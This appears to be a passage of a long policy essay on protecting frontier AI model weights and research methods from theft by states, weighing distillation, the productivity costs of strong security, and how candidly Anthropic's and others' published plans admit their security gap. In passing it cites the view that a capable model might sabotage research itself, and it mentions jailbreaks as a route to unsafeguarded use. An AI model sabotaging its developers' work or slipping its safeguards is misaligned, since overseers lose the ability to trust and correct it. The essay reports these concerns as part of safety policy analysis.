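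The same researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar point in an April memo, calling copied abilities "fragile foundations" (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Kimi K3 did well on published benchmarks but poorly on AISI and CAISI's test with real browser flaws, which fits this view. But tuning a model for public benchmarks would produce the same pattern, and Fable's safeguards may have kept Moonshot from copying Fable's hacking skills.

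Distillation therefore probably explains a good part of how companies short of chips stay only about half a year behind the leader, but much less of how they build strong models in the first place. It cannot take a company past the model it is copying, so a rival that wants to overtake the leader also needs its own research.

### Selling the model or keeping it

Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use. Every campaign it found targeted models on general sale. Withholding a model seems to be the most reliable defence against distillation, but the developer then loses much of the income that pays for the next one.

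In the formula, the lead depends on the ratio between the two sides' effective computing power, so selling access widens the lead only if the income multiplies the leader's computing power by more than distillation multiplies the rival's. If distillation triples the rival's effective computing power, the income has to more than triple the leader's. Selling access probably widens the lead compared with selling nothing, because investors would be unlikely to pay for today's data centres without customers. It is less clear that the leader gains by selling its best model immediately instead of a few months later.

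Keeping the best model private makes its weights more valuable to a thief. Suppose a distiller needs six months to match a model once it goes on sale, while a thief can get a stolen copy running in one month. If the leader sells its best model immediately, stealing it saves a rival five months. If the leader waits six months before selling, the distiller needs a year in total, and stealing the model saves 11 months. A rival with strong research of its own would gain less. But a laboratory that keeps its best model private needs better weight security than one that sells it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can yet keep out a state's hackers.

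A lead-then-share plan faces the same conflict more directly. Even if the leader keeps the weights and shares the model only through its own data centres, the rival can distil the model while the agreement lasts and keep what it has learned. The leader could prevent this by offering only an older model or results such as new medicines, but either would give the rival less reason to accept limits on its own AI.

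A leader whose plan needs time for safety work can more easily hold back new models. If it stops releasing them during that work, distillers soon have nothing better to copy. A rival that relied on distillation would keep the transcripts it already had but would slow down, while one that had stolen the weights could keep building from the leader's latest model.

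## What strong security costs the leader

Most measures that make a laboratory's weights, methods and models' answers harder to steal also get in the way of its own staff. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who put OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3, says the two companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and limit what employees can access. Rosen expects this to slow the improvement of models and carry a real economic cost, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. A plan that depends on a lead therefore has to account for the months lost to security as well as to theft.

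### How protection slows research

Engineers at an AI company download free software, search the web, log in from home and use outside coding tools. On an isolated network, somebody has to inspect and carry in whatever they need. *Implications of the AI security gap*, written by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research in a personal capacity, describes how researchers would also wait for permission to run some experiments or use some tools, and for somebody to unlock their workspace after a false alarm. They might be unable to take large results out of the network, because the data could reveal something about the weights.

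A researcher who runs one four-day experiment at a time finishes about 91 a year. Waiting a day for security approval before each one would cut that to 73, a fifth fewer. The real loss would probably be smaller, because people run several experiments at once and often have to wait for chips anyway. But the loss grows as AI systems take over research. If an agent could finish the same experiment in four hours, a one-day wait would cut its pace to a seventh of what it was. The laboratory would then need automatic checks, which an attacker could try to fool.

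Restricting staff access also slows work, because researchers can discuss their ideas with fewer colleagues and see fewer results from other teams. They may be unable to use the newest model, which will slow them more as models get better at research. A writer at Apollo Research thinks safety research could suffer most, because much of it means trying things out on the most capable model available.

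Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on model weights, thinks people exaggerate the burden of strong security. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, he says that most work in a laboratory does not require reading the weights of the full frontier model, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. That is plausible for engineers who prepare data or test a model by sending it questions, but less plausible for interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model. A laboratory could let them work through an interface that never reveals the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic listed a trial of such a system as a possible project but chose other projects.

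Supply-chain control mostly slows construction, but it also affects software. Laboratories rely on many free programs, some maintained by a single volunteer. A laboratory can write its own replacements, but new programs have had fewer users to find their flaws. The laboratory would also have to hire more engineers, any of whom could plant a flaw.

Securing hardware can cause delays of years. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI based on more than 100 interviews, gives the example of a small controller that monitors a server's temperature and power. The controller has privileged access to the server and keeps working when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of these chips. The report also describes power equipment with Chinese parts that could allow sabotage. A former intelligence official told Harris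 and Harris that the only guaranteed defence was to control every step from mining the minerals to installing the finished part. A laboratory that waited for trusted parts would get its computing power later and lose part of its lead.

### Anthropic's isolated-network project

The best public evidence on whether a leading laboratory could work this way comes from Anthropic, which tried the idea on a small scale in 2026. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets dated goals for security and safety. *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has finished or changed, documents the project.

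In February, Anthropic promised to choose one to three ambitious security projects by 1 April. On 2 April it announced two. One would simulate isolated networks at a very small scale, with a few limited remote connections and matching physical security, to find out how much they would reduce productivity. Anthropic planned to finish the first phase, a parts list and a rough analysis of costs and timelines, by 15 May. The other project would check that a model's answers came from a particular set of weights, to guard against tampering.

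On 5 May, ten days before the first deadline, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September so that it could use the same resources for a long list of ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety in the meantime. It added that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project. It had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity, and looked at the systems that would take longest to change. It had also listed the controls it needed and begun implementing them. It had given other work priority over the physical security measures. It planned to put systems for running models into isolated environments "in the near future".

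The October plan is consistent with the doubts of May, because a system that runs a finished model mostly takes in requests and sends out answers, which makes it easier to isolate than a research team that needs new data and software all day. Anthropic has not published the productivity loss that it built the prototypes to measure. It has also not said that it now considers isolated research feasible, and its public roadmap no longer has a dated goal for it.

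Delaying the isolated network was probably sensible, because it would do little good while a thief has easier ways in. But Anthropic thinks its AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, before its 1 July 2027 target for the ordinary security improvements.

Some preparation barely affects researchers' work. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post for laboratories' heads of security, recommends starting early on work that takes a long time but doesn't yet inconvenience anyone. For example, a laboratory could install extra network cables and leave them unused, or record which websites its employees use, with their consent, to learn what an isolated network would disrupt. Anthropic's list of controls also shortens a later move without slowing research now.

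### When security pays for itself

Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the chance of theft. Suppose that strong security slows the leader by 20% for a year while its rivals keep their pace. The leader loses 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months of lead. Suppose also that a theft would cut an eight-month lead to one month, a loss of seven months. The measures break even when

fall in the year's chance of theft = months lost to the slowdown ÷ months lost in a theft.

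Here that is 2.4 ÷ 7, or about 34 percentage points. If the chance of theft was already below 34%, even perfect security would shorten the lead by more than it saved. The next table gives the break-even point for other slowdowns and leads, assuming a theft always cuts the lead to one month.

| Slowdown for a year | 6-month lead | 8-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
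| 10% | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points | 5 points |
| 20% | 48 points | 34 points | 22 points | 10 points |
| 30% | 72 points | 51 points | 33 points | 16 points |

Strong security is easier to justify when the lead is larger, because the leader has more to lose from theft. With a 24-month lead, the top of the range in Anthropic's better scenario, even a 30% slowdown would be worth it if it lowered the chance of theft by 16 percentage points. The case for accepting such a slowdown is much weaker with a six-month lead, which is roughly the present one.

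The likely effect of better security depends on how often a state attempts theft. If each independent layer of defence stops half of all attempts, as assumed earlier, moving from SL3 to SL4 cuts an attempt's chance of success from 25% to 6%. If a state tries once a year, that 19-point fall is too small to justify a 20% slowdown at an eight-month lead. If it tries four times a year, the chance of at least one success falls from 68% to 23%, which is easily enough to justify the slowdown.

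Harris and Harris believe that the chance of theft is already very high. In an investigation between 2022 and early 2024, insiders told them that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. They conclude that the United States has no real lead until it secures its laboratories, and that faster progress before then helps China at least as much. If every advance leaked at once, the United States would lose no advantage by slowing down. But they name no theft of weights that others could check, and Chinese models still trail by half a year or more, so either much of the work does not leak or China lacks the chips to use it.

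The 20% figure is only an assumption, since no laboratory has published a measurement. The sum also omits several things that make security look better:

- A stolen model can do harm even if the lead survives. Its new owner could use it for hacking or to help make biological weapons. Harris and Harris think that Russia, which lacks the chips and researchers to train a leading model, might have enough computing power to run a stolen one.
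- The stolen model may also speed up the rival's research, as it does in *AI 2027*.
- The slowdown matters less if the theft happens anyway, because a rival with the newest checkpoint would be a month behind in either case. If the measures left a 10% chance of theft, this correction would lower the break-even fall from 34 points to about 31.

Strong security is harder to justify, however, if it also slows safety research. In the example, a leader that avoids theft has 5.6 months of lead left. If the same rules slow its safety work by 20%, it can do only 4.5 months' worth in that time. For a plan that spends its whole lead on safety, the break-even fall rises to about 50 points, even if the measures stop theft completely. A leader that already wants to slow down, as Amodei now proposes, would not mind slower progress on new capabilities, but it would still lose safety work.

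Restrictions on outgoing data also do little against sabotage. The Apollo Research writer expects that once a laboratory has good protection, sabotage, for example through doctored training data, will be easier than theft. A laboratory could accept all the drawbacks of isolation and still end up with a model that a foreign state had tampered with.

### Why one company will not pay alone

The break-even calculation assumes the leader is a single actor, but several American companies are close to the frontier. A company that slows by 20% falls behind competitors that don't by 2.4 months each year, while a spy can still steal from whichever company has the weakest defences.

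Suppose four companies have equally good models, and each has an independent 30% chance of losing its model to a state in a given year. The chance that at least one loses it is 76%. If one company cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance falls only to 67%, which is too little to justify the slowdown. If all four do the same, it falls to 19%. Strong security can therefore be worthwhile for the country even when it is a bad choice for each company acting alone.

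A former OpenAI researcher made a blunter version of this argument to Harris and Harris. He guessed that the company's leaders knew how exposed they were, but expected at most a mild penalty from the government, whereas if they fell behind they would lose power and their chance at glory. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. Other people Harris and Harris interviewed said the problem was that leaders underestimated spies. The security experts cited by UDN attributed the weak protection to the cost of security, the pressure to stay competitive and the lack of government involvement.

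### Legal requirements and government help

A law could put the same security burden on every American company. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, proposes requirements that rise with a model's risk (*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, 2025). Low-risk models would remain unregulated. Companies with intermediate-risk models would have to publish information, run safety tests and keep weights and new methods secret. High-risk models would need government-audited data centres, cleared staff, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets.

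Such a law would remove the disadvantage of being the only careful company at home, but all the companies would still lose the 2.4 months to China. Arnold would base the thresholds partly on a model's ability to plan and make decisions on its own, but he points out that secure data centres take years to build while models advance in months. A company that began building when its model crossed the threshold would finish too late, so the law would have to require preparation well before then.

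Arnold also supports the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan bill that would have the NSA write a security playbook for AI. Good advice would help companies that want it, but a playbook alone would not solve the competitive problem. He wants the government to share the cost of security, which would make the requirements easier for companies to accept.

Other kinds of help could reduce the slowdown itself. Harris and Harris recommend that the government subsidise tools that make high-security research less cumbersome, with private companies leading the work. They believe usable prototypes could be ready within 12 months. Like Nevo and Rosen, they also want government agencies to share their security skills and warnings about foreign spies. If such help halved a 20% slowdown, the break-even fall at an eight-month lead would be 17 points instead of 34. This makes such help the most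 attractive of these options for a plan that depends on a lead, although nobody has shown that the tools would work that well.

### A single national project

The most drastic proposal is to bring the leading work into one national project, which people often compare to the Manhattan Project. It would have fewer copies of the weights to guard, could vet everyone involved and could build a secure site from the start. It would also end the competition in which careful companies lose. Harris and Harris suggest that the Department of Energy supervise the project but not run it day to day, because most of the specialists they asked thought the government would do that badly. Under their plan, private companies would keep building the models and investors would share in the profits, while the government would pay for security, control of the AI and oversight.

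A single national project would also be a larger target. Everyone Harris and Harris spoke to agreed that its energy use would make it impossible to hide. Spreading it over several sites might help, but intelligence specialists told them that the links between the sites would be too easy to attack. AI Frontiers argues that rivals would consider nearly any effort to get in justified. In the example above, four well-protected companies together had a 19% chance of losing a model each year. A national project would be safer only if its own chance stayed below that, even though a state could concentrate on it all the effort it had previously divided among the companies.

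A saboteur could also disable the secure site, which would force the project to stop or move the model somewhere less safe. Harris and Harris describe an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months. Fixing the vulnerability would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, so the threat is a better reason to protect the buildings than to reject the project.

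Concentration of power is harder to fix. If the project succeeded, a handful of people could control the most powerful technology in the world, and secrecy would keep that group small. Harris and Harris want independent leaders to sign off on major decisions, and they look for ideas in the rules for launching nuclear weapons. But they admit that such checks would slow progress, which would use up some of the lead the project was meant to protect. Private companies that automate their research could concentrate power in much the same way, with less public oversight.

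A national project also needs researchers to join. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota. Harris and Harris expect many of the best to accept the inconvenience because they see the work as a calling. Both could be right about different people, but losing even a minority could slow the project. The ordinary government process could take months or years to grant security clearances to those who join.

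Moving to stronger security may take longer than the lead lasts. One security expert told Harris and Harris that even SL4 would take at least one and a half to two years and a "massive investment", and that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres. Several teams studying how to upgrade existing ones had tentatively concluded that it could not be done. On the expert's estimate, a laboratory that started on SL4 when Harris and Harris published their report in April 2025 could have finished between October 2026 and April 2027, and one that starts in December 2026 would finish in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. In the meantime, the weights would stay in the old data centres, and a state that learned of the move would have good reason to steal them before it was complete.

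## Whether the published plans admit the security gap

Until the laboratories can keep out a state's spies, every plan that relies on a lead has a security gap, because the plan assumes more protection than exists. The authors of a plan can tell readers this or leave them to find out. Four questions test how candid they are:

1. Do they name theft by a state as a way the plan could fail?
2. Do they state the protection they assume?
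3. Do they state the protection that exists?
4. Do they explain what happens if the gap stays open?

An author can answer all four and still get the answers wrong, so candour is only a minimum.

The table below applies the questions to six documents. Two come from outside the laboratories, *AI 2027* and one by Aschenbrenner. Anthropic published the other four: its Risk Reports; its policy paper *2028*; its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks; and its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), which sets out what the company wants governments to require of leading developers.

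| Document | Theft by a state as a way to fail | Protection assumed or asked for | Protection that exists | If the gap stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | Yes | Isolated data centres, strict vetting, government help | Little better than a start-up's | The lead vanishes, or the leader waits and may lose it |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Yes, it happens in the story | Enough to stop the best-resourced states, after about 12 months' work | Enough to stop criminal gangs | A two-month lead and a race |
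| Risk Reports, 2026 | As a danger to the public | ASL-3 | ASL-3, which does not stop a state that targets the company | In February, Anthropic judged the risks from its models low |
| *2028*, May 2026 | Rivals catch up through chips and distillation instead | No recommendation on weights | Not in its recommendations | A lost lead, but from other causes |
| Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | As a danger to the public | A programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise" | Not in its section on security | Companies report a theft to the government within 15 days |
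| Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | As a danger to the public | About SL4, as advice to the whole industry | ASL-3 | Anthropic promises to hold back only in certain cases |

Only the two outside documents treat theft mainly as the loss of a lead. Anthropic's documents mostly treat it as a way for dangerous abilities to reach people who would misuse them. Both dangers are real, but protection that is enough against one may not be enough against the other.

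### "Lock Down the Labs"

Aschenbrenner deals with theft in a chapter of *Situational Awareness* called "Lock Down the Labs". His greatest fear is that China steals the weights of an AI that can do AI research, just before an intelligence explosion. China could then start an explosion of its own, and "any lead the US had would vanish."

The protection he calls for includes isolated data centres for running models as well as training them, because companies will need far more computers to run models and may guard those computers less. Researchers would work in secure rooms, pass strict vetting and need several people's approval to run any code. The NSA or a similar agency would keep attacking the system to test it. A security specialist told him that even after a private crash programme, China would probably still get the weights if it made them its top priority, and that only something close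 to a government project could bring the chance below 10%.

He also says that if nobody does this in time, superintelligence would be close while proper security was still years away. The United States would then have to either press ahead and in effect hand the technology to Beijing, or wait for the security work and risk losing its lead.

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on secrecy more than most. He thinks the methods that American laboratories develop before they reach human-level AI could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, provided they don't leak. At the growth rates used for leaked methods above, a tenfold advantage is worth about 10 months and a hundredfold one about 20. He wants a lead of one to two years, and could lose most of that lead to spies who stole only the methods. He therefore wants methods secured against state spies years earlier than weights.

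Aschenbrenner's forecast is less convincing than his reasoning. He predicted in 2024 that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026 at the latest. He also expected that without those breakthroughs Chinese developers would get stuck when they ran out of useful text to train on. They did not get stuck, but either leaks or independent discovery could explain that. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who says he assumes China gets "nightly downloads" of American research.

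His description of the laboratories may be exaggerated too. He wrote that they could barely defend themselves against amateurs, which would put them at about SL1. The assessments that the Financial Times reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Probably the companies improved a great deal in those two and a half years, and he also overstated the problem to get attention.

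Still, Aschenbrenner does not treat the problem as hopeless. He points to trading firms, whose staff could give away a profitable strategy in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. The comparison is encouraging for everyday leaks, but trading firms mainly have to worry about competitors, and an intelligence agency can offer or threaten much more. He also cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly withheld his graphite measurements in 1940. German scientists then measured graphite incorrectly, had no published result to correct them, and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed their bomb project. Withholding the result had that effect only because the German scientists had made a mistake.

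He credits Google DeepMind with candour. In 2024 its safety framework had five security levels, from 0 to 4, and by his account the company admitted to being at level 0. He thought a laboratory needed level 4 to have any chance against a top-priority state operation. The admission is more than two years old and doesn't show how secure Google is today, but few companies have answered the third question so plainly.

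### Other hard calls

*AI 2027* depicts the theft openly, and its security supplement estimates how long it would take to build a defence. But the company being defended is fictional, and Kokotajlo and colleagues ask nobody to rely on its lead, so they can admit the security gap more easily than people seeking support for a plan.

Amodei has moved towards naming theft as a threat. His plans of 2024 and January 2026 would deny chips to autocracies, which would limit what a thief could do with a stolen model but would not prevent the theft. In September he also backed stronger protection against theft. This implies that present protection is too weak, but he did not specify a level of security, so readers cannot tell how much stronger it has to be.

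The Advanced AI Framework asks more of companies than *2028*, which came out a month earlier. It calls model weights high-value targets for "sophisticated state actors" and would make companies test their defences against outsiders and insiders. Companies would have 15 days to tell the government about any theft of weights that they discovered or had good reason to suspect. The rule would not cover thefts that companies failed to notice. The reports would help officials judge the size of the American lead, but they would be exempt from public-records laws, so the public could infer little more than it can now from the absence of a known theft.

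Anthropic does not specify the required security level in the framework, but its Responsible Scaling Policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for a model that can automate AI research. A state would surely make stealing such a model a top priority, and defending against that calls for SL5, so a laboratory could meet Anthropic's recommendation and still have a security gap.

The recommendation also exempts members of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Under the recommendation, developers should prepare for the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime, but need not treat its members as threats to each other's weights. This makes sense for avoiding a catastrophe, because a thief that follows the same safety rules is less dangerous. It makes less sense for a plan that depends on a lead, because the American lead would still be gone if China joined the regime and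 then stole the model.

Another difficulty is that a model could do a large share of a laboratory's research, and be well worth stealing, before the recommendation applied to it. Anthropic applies the recommendation once a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or once AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. In its example, normal progress multiplies effective computing power by nine in a year, and a doubled rate would multiply it by about 81. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI which only keeps progress from slowing down does not count.

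### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic's earlier promises were firmer. The 14 May version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) based the security a model required on the model's abilities. A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress needed "at minimum" the ASL-4 security standard, which would protect its weights from state-level attackers. Anthropic promised to set out the details before it trained or released such a model.

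It also explained what it would do if it fell short of ASL-3, the next standard down. It would first look for a stopgap, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and would delete the weights if no stopgap was good enough. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the standard was in place. Few companies have given such a definite answer to the fourth question.

But a footnote qualified the promise to pause. If a competitor passed one of the danger thresholds without comparable protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

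The May version also changed a footnote on insiders. Until then, ASL-3 excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. From 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders, including an engineer with access who decided to sell a model for their own profit. Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" in its version history.

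Later that month, Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect for the first time, for Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic changed a rule it was about to break, but no public evidence shows whether it could have met the old version.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change, which its current policy still records. First, ASL-3 was meant to stop people with basic training from using AI to make weapons of mass destruction. That danger grows when many people can use a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft of the weights. Second, for models that can do the work of a junior researcher, the main danger was sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require theft.

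Both reasons are sound for the dangers they address, but neither concerns a rival government that wants to catch up. A state needs only one copy, and the few employees who could take one are the people it would try to recruit. Anthropic had used similar reasoning in October 2024, when it dropped a promise to protect its less dangerous models against distillation because none had reached a harmful level of ability. But a weaker competitor can still learn a good deal from such a model. Anthropic designed these standards to prevent misuse, so people who treat them as protection for an American lead expect something it never promised below ASL-4.

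### The argument over cloud companies

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accused the company of breaking even the narrower promise. Anthropic had promised to be "highly protected" against corporate espionage teams, but to serve its customers it keeps copies of Claude's weights in many data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, a team could alter the access records, reach a machine that held the weights and copy them from its memory. Because it is extremely difficult to protect a computer from someone with unlimited physical access, he concluded that Anthropic was probably not protected against espionage teams at three of the companies with the best opportunity to steal the weights.

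He did not think such a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would try within a year at about 6%. He objected that Anthropic was not doing something it had promised, though he did not find the arrangement especially reckless. He had long thought the company's security promises "unrealistically aggressive".

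Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that ASL-3 protections covered every cloud environment and that he could not discuss particular partners. He later told Habryka that the May change dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, wrote that the threat was out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams dedicated to stealing from their partners, and he worried mostly about individual terrorists and small groups.

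Habryka took this to mean that Anthropic counted cloud executives as insiders, whereas everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean the company's own staff. Karnofsky then clarified that he had meant only people with authorised access to the weights. He believed Anthropic was well protected against cloud staff who could reach the machines but had no such authorisation, though he added that this was not his judgement to make.

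The text supports Habryka's reading of the promise. In the 2025 policy, the footnote on insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and a separate requirement covers models in a partner's data centres. The text does not show whether a cloud company could have copied the weights. Clinton and Karnofsky knew more than Habryka did, but they had an interest in the answer and could not publish their evidence. So neither Habryka's charge nor Anthropic's denial has been proven.

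The dispute matters less for a national lead than it seems to, because Amazon stealing Claude's weights would not help China. But a foreign agency could recruit someone at any data centre that holds a copy.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording. The next version of the policy, three months later, has no list of attackers. Anthropic moved that information to the Risk Reports.

### The February 2026 rewrite

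The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the old one had pushed the company to build stronger safeguards and that competitors had adopted similar frameworks. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the later requirements might be impossible for one company to meet alone. As an example, it quoted RAND's finding that SL5 was "currently not possible".

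The quotation only partly supports the change. The finding was not new, since RAND published it in 2024 and Anthropic had listed the same report as guidance in its 2025 policy. It was also about SL5, while the old promise was about state-level attackers in general, which SL4 partly covers. However, Anthropic had warned that a model able to speed up AI research might need more than ASL-4, so it could fairly have concluded that it had promised something close to SL5 without knowing how to deliver it.

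The new policy makes security against state attackers a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic says of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does promise to complete ambitious security research projects, such as the small-scale trial of isolated networks, and to keep and analyse records of all its important development work. The policy no longer includes the threat to delete weights, but Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in some cases.

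Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary in two cases. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It then needs a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, which would probably require security of about SL4. In the second, it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk, and it promises to do at least as well.

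The first promise requires Anthropic to hold back only while it believes it has a significant lead, and a theft could end that lead. A laboratory with weak security would therefore be more likely to have its model stolen and so be released from its obligation to be careful. If Anthropic did not notice the theft, it would keep holding back because of a lead it no longer had. The condition may also be impossible to satisfy, since nobody outside a secret state programme could have clear evidence of its progress.

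The second promise makes more sense, because improving security at one company does little to stop a state from stealing another American company's model. But Anthropic needs strong evidence of its competitors' security before the promise applies, and laboratories keep most of that information secret. Each laboratory could be waiting for the others to publish proof of their security.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says the change leaves "almost no meaningful commitments at all" on the release of models. He argues that a company that has to produce only a good argument, and decides for itself what a good argument is, can always find one when it matters enough. This goes a little too far, since the policy requires outside review in some cases, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, can ask for more.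 But he has a point about theft, because an outsider could have checked whether Anthropic had met a written standard against state-level theft, or had at least deleted the weights. It is much harder to check whether the company's argument is strong enough.

### False claims, silence and misplaced admissions

The documents could mislead readers by stating something false, by not mentioning the security gap, or by admitting it in one place and leaving it out of the plan it affects. These three cases deserve different treatment.

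Outsiders have not shown any security claim in a published plan to be false. The nearest case is Anthropic's 2025 statement that its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, it said that the later safeguards might be impossible without collective action. This looks like a bad forecast that the company corrected in public. Keeping the promise on paper while quietly lowering the standard would have been worse, and Anthropic says it considered and rejected that option.

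Companies more often say nothing about the security gap. OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times, for example, gives no indication of whether it could keep its models from China. Silence also helps a company avoid criticism, because critics can quote only companies that speak, and this is why most of the criticism here concerns Anthropic.

An admission made outside the plan itself is the hardest to judge. Anthropic said in its February Risk Report, three months before *2028*, that its protection did not cover states that specifically target it. So the company expected a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 from a policy that did nothing to protect its own models from the rival it wanted to beat.

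One can defend this omission. A policy paper on competition with China has different readers from a risk assessment and need not repeat everything in it. The June framework asked the government to impose security requirements on companies, so Anthropic was not hiding the subject from lawmakers. And theft does not make the recommendations in *2028* wrong, since chip controls would also limit China's use of a stolen model.

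The omission matters more to the forecast than to the advice. A lawmaker who learned that Anthropic could not keep out Chinese spies would probably still support chip controls, but would have much less confidence in a 24-month lead and might put money into security before anything else. A single sentence pointing readers to the Risk Report could have fixed the omission.

When Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports, it said it hoped that publicising the gap between its security and its recommendations would raise awareness and lead to better policy. That reasoning counts against leaving the gap out of the short paper on China, which policymakers are more likely to read than a long technical report.

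The omission is a serious fault in the plan, because readers of *2028* cannot tell that one of the conditions for its better future is missing. It is not dishonest, since Anthropic had already published the admission under its own name, and a company that wanted to deceive lawmakers would hardly have done so. Aschenbrenner argues for an American lead and still states the weakness in the same work.

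### How much a company can safely disclose

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything about their security, since a thief would benefit from knowing the exact limit on outgoing data or which controls have exceptions. Anthropic blacks out parts of its Frontier Safety Roadmap to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections. It also says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers because they keep adapting.

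Answering the four questions requires disclosing much less than that. A state agency learns little from a company's admission that it can stop criminals but not states, because the agency knows its own abilities and can test the company's defences. The admission might encourage smaller states to attempt theft, which is a real drawback. But once a company has made the admission, repeating it in a second document gives attackers nothing new, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify leaving it out of the document where it belongs. Companies can safely publish some other facts too. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require about 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. Outsiders could track such a figure over time without learning how any defence works. The current policy gives no equivalent figure.

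A plan that relies on an AI lead should address theft, because theft directly undermines the assumption that rivals cannot take the lead away. No plan can list every risk, and a paper about AI competition need not discuss pandemics or a financial crisis, though either could upset its plan. But an author who asks readers to accept large sacrifices for a lead, such as losing the Chinese market for chips, owes them at least a sentence on how easily that lead could be stolen.

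Anthropic deserves credit for telling the public that it cannot stop a determined state. If critics treat that admission as worse than OpenAI's silence, companies will learn to say less. It is fairer to count silence as a "no" to each question and to judge a company that answers by the quality of its answers.

Outside reviewers could check some of what the public cannot see. Under the current policy, they would receive the Risk Report with few or no redactions, publish their view of the company's reasoning and say whether its redactions were justified, without revealing the redacted material. This would also address Anthropic's complaint in December that RAND had rated its security without access to its systems. But the policy requires such a review only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information that outsiders need to judge the risk, or when the Long-Term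 Benefit Trust asks for one. Once a model can automate AI research, a state would already have strong reason to steal it, and the company would have little time to fix any weakness the reviewers found.

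## Changing a plan so that theft does not end it

An author who expects a theft to succeed can drop at least one of the four claims that a lead-dependent plan relies on: that the favoured actor is ahead, that its lead will last long enough, that it will use the lead as promised, and that rivals cannot take the lead away. There are five main ways to do this, and each makes the plan depend on something new.

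### Resting the lead on chips

A leader can rely on its advantage in chips, which nobody can copy over a network, and accept that rivals may steal its models and methods. It can then claim only that rivals cannot take away the part of its lead that comes from chips.

A rival that learned every method at once would still trail by 7.1 months with a fifth of the leader's chips, and by 10.6 months with an eleventh, according to the formula for leaked methods. If it also stole the best model, the leader would need time to regain that lead, because the stolen model would at first be better than any the rival could train itself. If the rival were one month behind once it had the copy running, and did nothing but run it, the leader would need about six months to rebuild a 7.1-month lead and nearly ten to rebuild a 10.6-month lead. A rival that built on the copy would keep the lead short for longer.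 Having more chips also does little for a leader that has stopped building better models to work on safety.

The plan now depends on export controls. If smuggling and rented data centres raised the rival from a fifth of the leader's chips to half, the advantage in chips would be worth only 3.1 months. According to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, export controls "may buy time" but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because developers around the world now build on freely available models. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. Downloads show who supplies the world's developers but not who has the most capable model, so Just Security's objection is stronger against a plan to set global standards than against one that needs a few months for safety work.

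Dave Banerjee, who has listed the reasons an attacker might steal weights, thinks a country such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. He sees more value in stealing an internal-only model that could speed up the thief's own research.

### Not building what nobody can protect

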